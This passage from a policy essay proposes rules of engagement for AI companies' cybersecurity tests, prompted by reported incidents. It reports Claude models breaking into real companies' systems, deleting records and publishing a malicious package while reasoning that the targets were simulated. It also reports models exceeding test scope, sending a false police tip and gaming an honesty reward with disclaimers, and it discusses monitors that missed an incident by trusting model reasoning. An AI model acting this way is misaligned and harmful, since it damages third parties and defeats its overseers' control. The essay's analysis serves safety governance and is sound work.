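| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Got into a real company's database, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not |
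| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic took months to detect the incidents. The earliest of the three disclosed in July dated from April, and the Opus 4.6 incident dated from January. Anthropic began looking only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in the records of 141,006 test runs. This first search missed some records, so the January incident emerged only in August, when staff were collecting files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

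The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. By September it thought this account had relied too much on the models' own explanations. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

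Two later disclosures involved different failures. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on US government websites. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real site and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case, which Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting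 it "unacceptable".

Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The cutoff will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration, and no company or government has adopted it. It takes its bracketed blanks, restrictive default and retained exception from the Sanremo Handbook. Some of its content comes from practices that Anthropic asked its outside testers to adopt in August, as described in the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

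> **Cybersecurity tests of models with reduced safeguards**
>
> 1. Nobody may run a test in which the model can reach a system outside the test environment.
> 2. Nobody may start a test until (SPECIFY a person who did not build the environment) has tried every connection out of it, found each one closed and signed a record. The record expires after (SPECIFY hours), or as soon as anyone changes the environment.
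> 3. The person running the test must tell the model which systems it may touch (SPECIFY systems) and give it a way to end the test.
> 4. Only (SPECIFY officer) may grant an exception to clause 1. The request must state in writing why the test needs outside access, what will happen without it, which outside systems the model may reach and how staff will stop it from going further. The officer must answer in writing. If the officer does not answer, the request is refused. An exception covers one test, and clause 2 still applies to every other connection.
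> 5. If the model goes outside its limits, or may have done so, whoever notices must stop the test at once. Only (SPECIFY officer) may allow it to restart.
> 6. Within (SPECIFY hours) of learning of a possible breach, the company must tell the affected organisations and (SPECIFY outside body).

For the trial, suppose a security engineer makes the check and the record lasts 24 hours. The officer is the head of security, who is not responsible for the model's release date. The deadline in clause 6 is also 24 hours. The outside body is California's Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53.

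The engineer at the keyboard would have a card with much less on it.

> **Before you start a cyber test** (as of: SPECIFY date)
>
> Do not start the test until you have seen today's signed isolation check. Tell the model what it may touch. Never connect a test to the internet without written permission from the head of security. If the model gets out, stop the test without waiting for permission. If you are not sure, stop the test. Call security and delete nothing.

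The fifth line is there because an engineer who has spent weeks preparing a test will be tempted to wait for better evidence. Stopping a test by mistake wastes some computing time, but stopping it too late can do more harm. The Mythos 5 package was public for only about an hour and still ran on 15 systems.

### The incidents, clause by clause

Clause 1 would have done almost nothing to prevent the four capture-the-flag incidents. Staff who believed a test was isolated would have thought it complied with the ban on live systems, and started it. The planners of the Minab strike were in a similar position because their database was outdated.

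Clause 2 is the one that might have worked. Anthropic says that carefully validating internet access before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The connection had been left open, so the models did not need to find a hidden flaw, and an engineer who tried the connection from inside the environment would probably have noticed. The two companies had misunderstood each other, so reading the configuration or asking Irregular might not have been enough. The clause therefore requires someone to try the connections.

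It would have been less useful against the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. An honest check could still have found every known route closed. Anthropic now also asks its partners to have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real test begins.

Clause 3 could also have helped, though how much depends on the model. Anthropic's prompts described the environment but set no limits on where to look for the hidden data. Anthropic now thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It wants them phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") because a statement of fact can turn out to be false. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when replays included clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 responded less to clues that its surroundings were real, so instructions might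 not have been enough for it.

The second half of the clause, a way to end the test, is there because of the January incident. It may also help when an exercise is broken. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to the internet after having trouble reaching their fictional targets. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution.

#### Stopping and reporting

Clause 5 would have failed as drafted, because an engineer can use the right to stop a test only while watching it. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and for most tests Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

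A monitor could do the watching, but what it checks matters. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, those that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classed everything as simulated on the basis of that reasoning. The air adviser on the Vincennes likewise passed on a false report without checking his own console. The trigger in clause 5 should therefore be a fact about the network, such as any connection to an address not on the list, whatever explanation the model gives.

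Clause 6 has the same weakness, since its deadline starts only when the company learns of the breach. Anthropic found the three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July. It would have missed a 24-hour deadline by about two days, a small delay compared with the three months or so before anyone looked. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have reported them.

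The draft therefore needs two more sentences:

> 7. A monitor that can end the test must watch the model's network traffic throughout the test. Within (SPECIFY days) of the test ending, someone outside the test team must review the traffic log and sign a record of the result.

With a limit of seven days, a reviewer should have found the January break-in by early February, before any of the others happened. But a tired reviewer might have signed without reading. Anthropic has had a related problem in training, where staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

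#### The exception

The British case tests clause 4. Internet access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time, so an officer might well have approved a request for it as routine. The clause would have helped mainly by raising the question of how staff would stop the model from going further. If the answer was that nobody would be watching, a careful officer should have refused.

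Clause 5 could have limited the damage after a bad approval. The first unsanctioned action would have stopped the test until the officer allowed a restart, so eight of the nine runs might never have happened. That assumes the runs took place one after another and that someone noticed the first problem in time.

It is also unclear whose officer should decide, because the model belonged to Anthropic but the test belonged to a government institute that Anthropic does not command. For partners that test its unreleased models, Anthropic now says it will consider internet access case by case, depending on whether it and the partner can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. This is close to clause 4, but the published practices do not name the person who decides or require a written request. The simplest solution is probably a contract that requires both sides to approve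 an exception and lets either side stop the test.

#### Cases outside the rule

The draft rule would not have covered many of the October cases. It covers cybersecurity tests of models with reduced safeguards, but some of the cases happened while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for ordinary work. Most people also wouldn't consider sending a form to a police website a cyberattack.

Anthropic's suspension covers more because it applies to every internal evaluation, whatever the subject. It is also easier to obey and to check. But tests without the internet are less realistic, and Anthropic had already called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. The suspension also seems to leave out everyday internal use, which needs its own rule. That rule could simply require a person's approval before an agent submits anything to an outside organisation.

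### Does the comparison with soldiers hold?

People who write about rules of engagement for AI usually mean military AI. The closest proposal to this one would use such rules to govern the systems that armed forces operate, not developers' conduct. There seems to be no published proposal of such rules for an AI company's own staff, so few people have argued about whether they would work. Five objections seem serious.

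#### No superior commands a private company

A captain who breaks the rules answers to an admiral, whereas the head of security in the draft works for the chief executive, who could overrule a refusal or delete the clause. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the October disclosures prompted a White House directive to AI companies to secure their systems. But a president generally cannot give a private company orders unless a statute provides the power, so the White House is not a substitute for the admiral.

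This is right about the chief executive, but the incidents began with engineers and a contractor who set up tests that they wrongly thought were safe. A company can give orders to its engineers and withhold its models from a contractor that will not accept the rule. To bind its leadership as well, the company could put the rule in its SB 53 framework, although it could still amend the framework before breaking the rule.

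#### Models are harder to predict than soldiers

Soldiers share the same training, understand what a civilian is and know that they may go to prison for breaking the rules. Anthropic's checks before release did not show that its models would behave this badly, and it could not find a single root cause afterwards. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real behaviour.

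The draft does not depend on predicting any of this, because its orders are to people. An engineer can check a connection without knowing what the model would do with it, just as a soldier can keep a rifle unloaded without knowing who might pick it up. If anything, unpredictable models strengthen the case for a restrictive default. The objection has more force against clause 3, which relies on the model to follow instructions. A rule with only that clause would be weak.

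#### Rules go stale

A rule often has to use something people can check as a substitute for what its author cares about. Researchers at LawAI call it "governance misspecification" when the substitute stops serving the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research, where the same problem occurs in training. For instance, Anthropic tried to reward one model for honesty and found that it earned the reward by adding many disclaimers.

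The draft has several substitutes of this kind. It treats a signed record as evidence that the environment is closed, but staff under pressure may learn to produce the record without doing the check. The phrase "reduced safeguards" was meant to identify the dangerous tests, but Haiku 4.5 misled a police force without any special test. "Outside the test environment" could become hard to apply if agents routinely work across many companies' systems.

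A company could keep the duty to verify isolation fixed and review the blanks every few months, as military drafters do with supplemental measures. A rule that begins with a prohibition also tends to stay safer over time than one that lists forbidden acts, because staff have to ask permission for a new kind of test, and the request shows the officer that the rule no longer fits. Neither approach fixes a rule whose scope is too narrow, as the October cases show, so someone has to compare the rule regularly with the incidents it failed to cover.

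#### Rivals may not be bound

A company that tests slowly may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic says it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry to slow down.

The argument is weak for this rule. Checking an environment and reading a log might take a few hours, while companies spend months on a model. After the incidents, Anthropic voluntarily accepted much longer delays. It paused its partners' tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some of the riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI had paused some work too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A rival's carelessness also doesn't excuse a break-in at a third company, which gains nothing from the race.

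The argument would be stronger if clause 5 stopped a whole series of tests for months. The head of security would then face pressure to allow a restart, and the written record might be the only evidence of that pressure.

#### Secrecy

Like armed forces, AI companies may want to keep their rules secret, since a full description of a test environment could help someone attack it. Victims may also want secrecy. In October Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A published rule might also end up in training data, and a model could then learn what its monitors look for.

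But most of the draft contains no secrets. A company could publish the clauses, the deadlines and the officer's title, and keep the network details and the monitor's settings private. An outside examiner could read the signed records and report how many tests started without one.

That works only if the examiner is free to publish the number. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since given up the veto for METR's embedded team. For its investigation of the four incidents, METR also has access to the test records and to employees, whom Anthropic has allowed to share confidential information.
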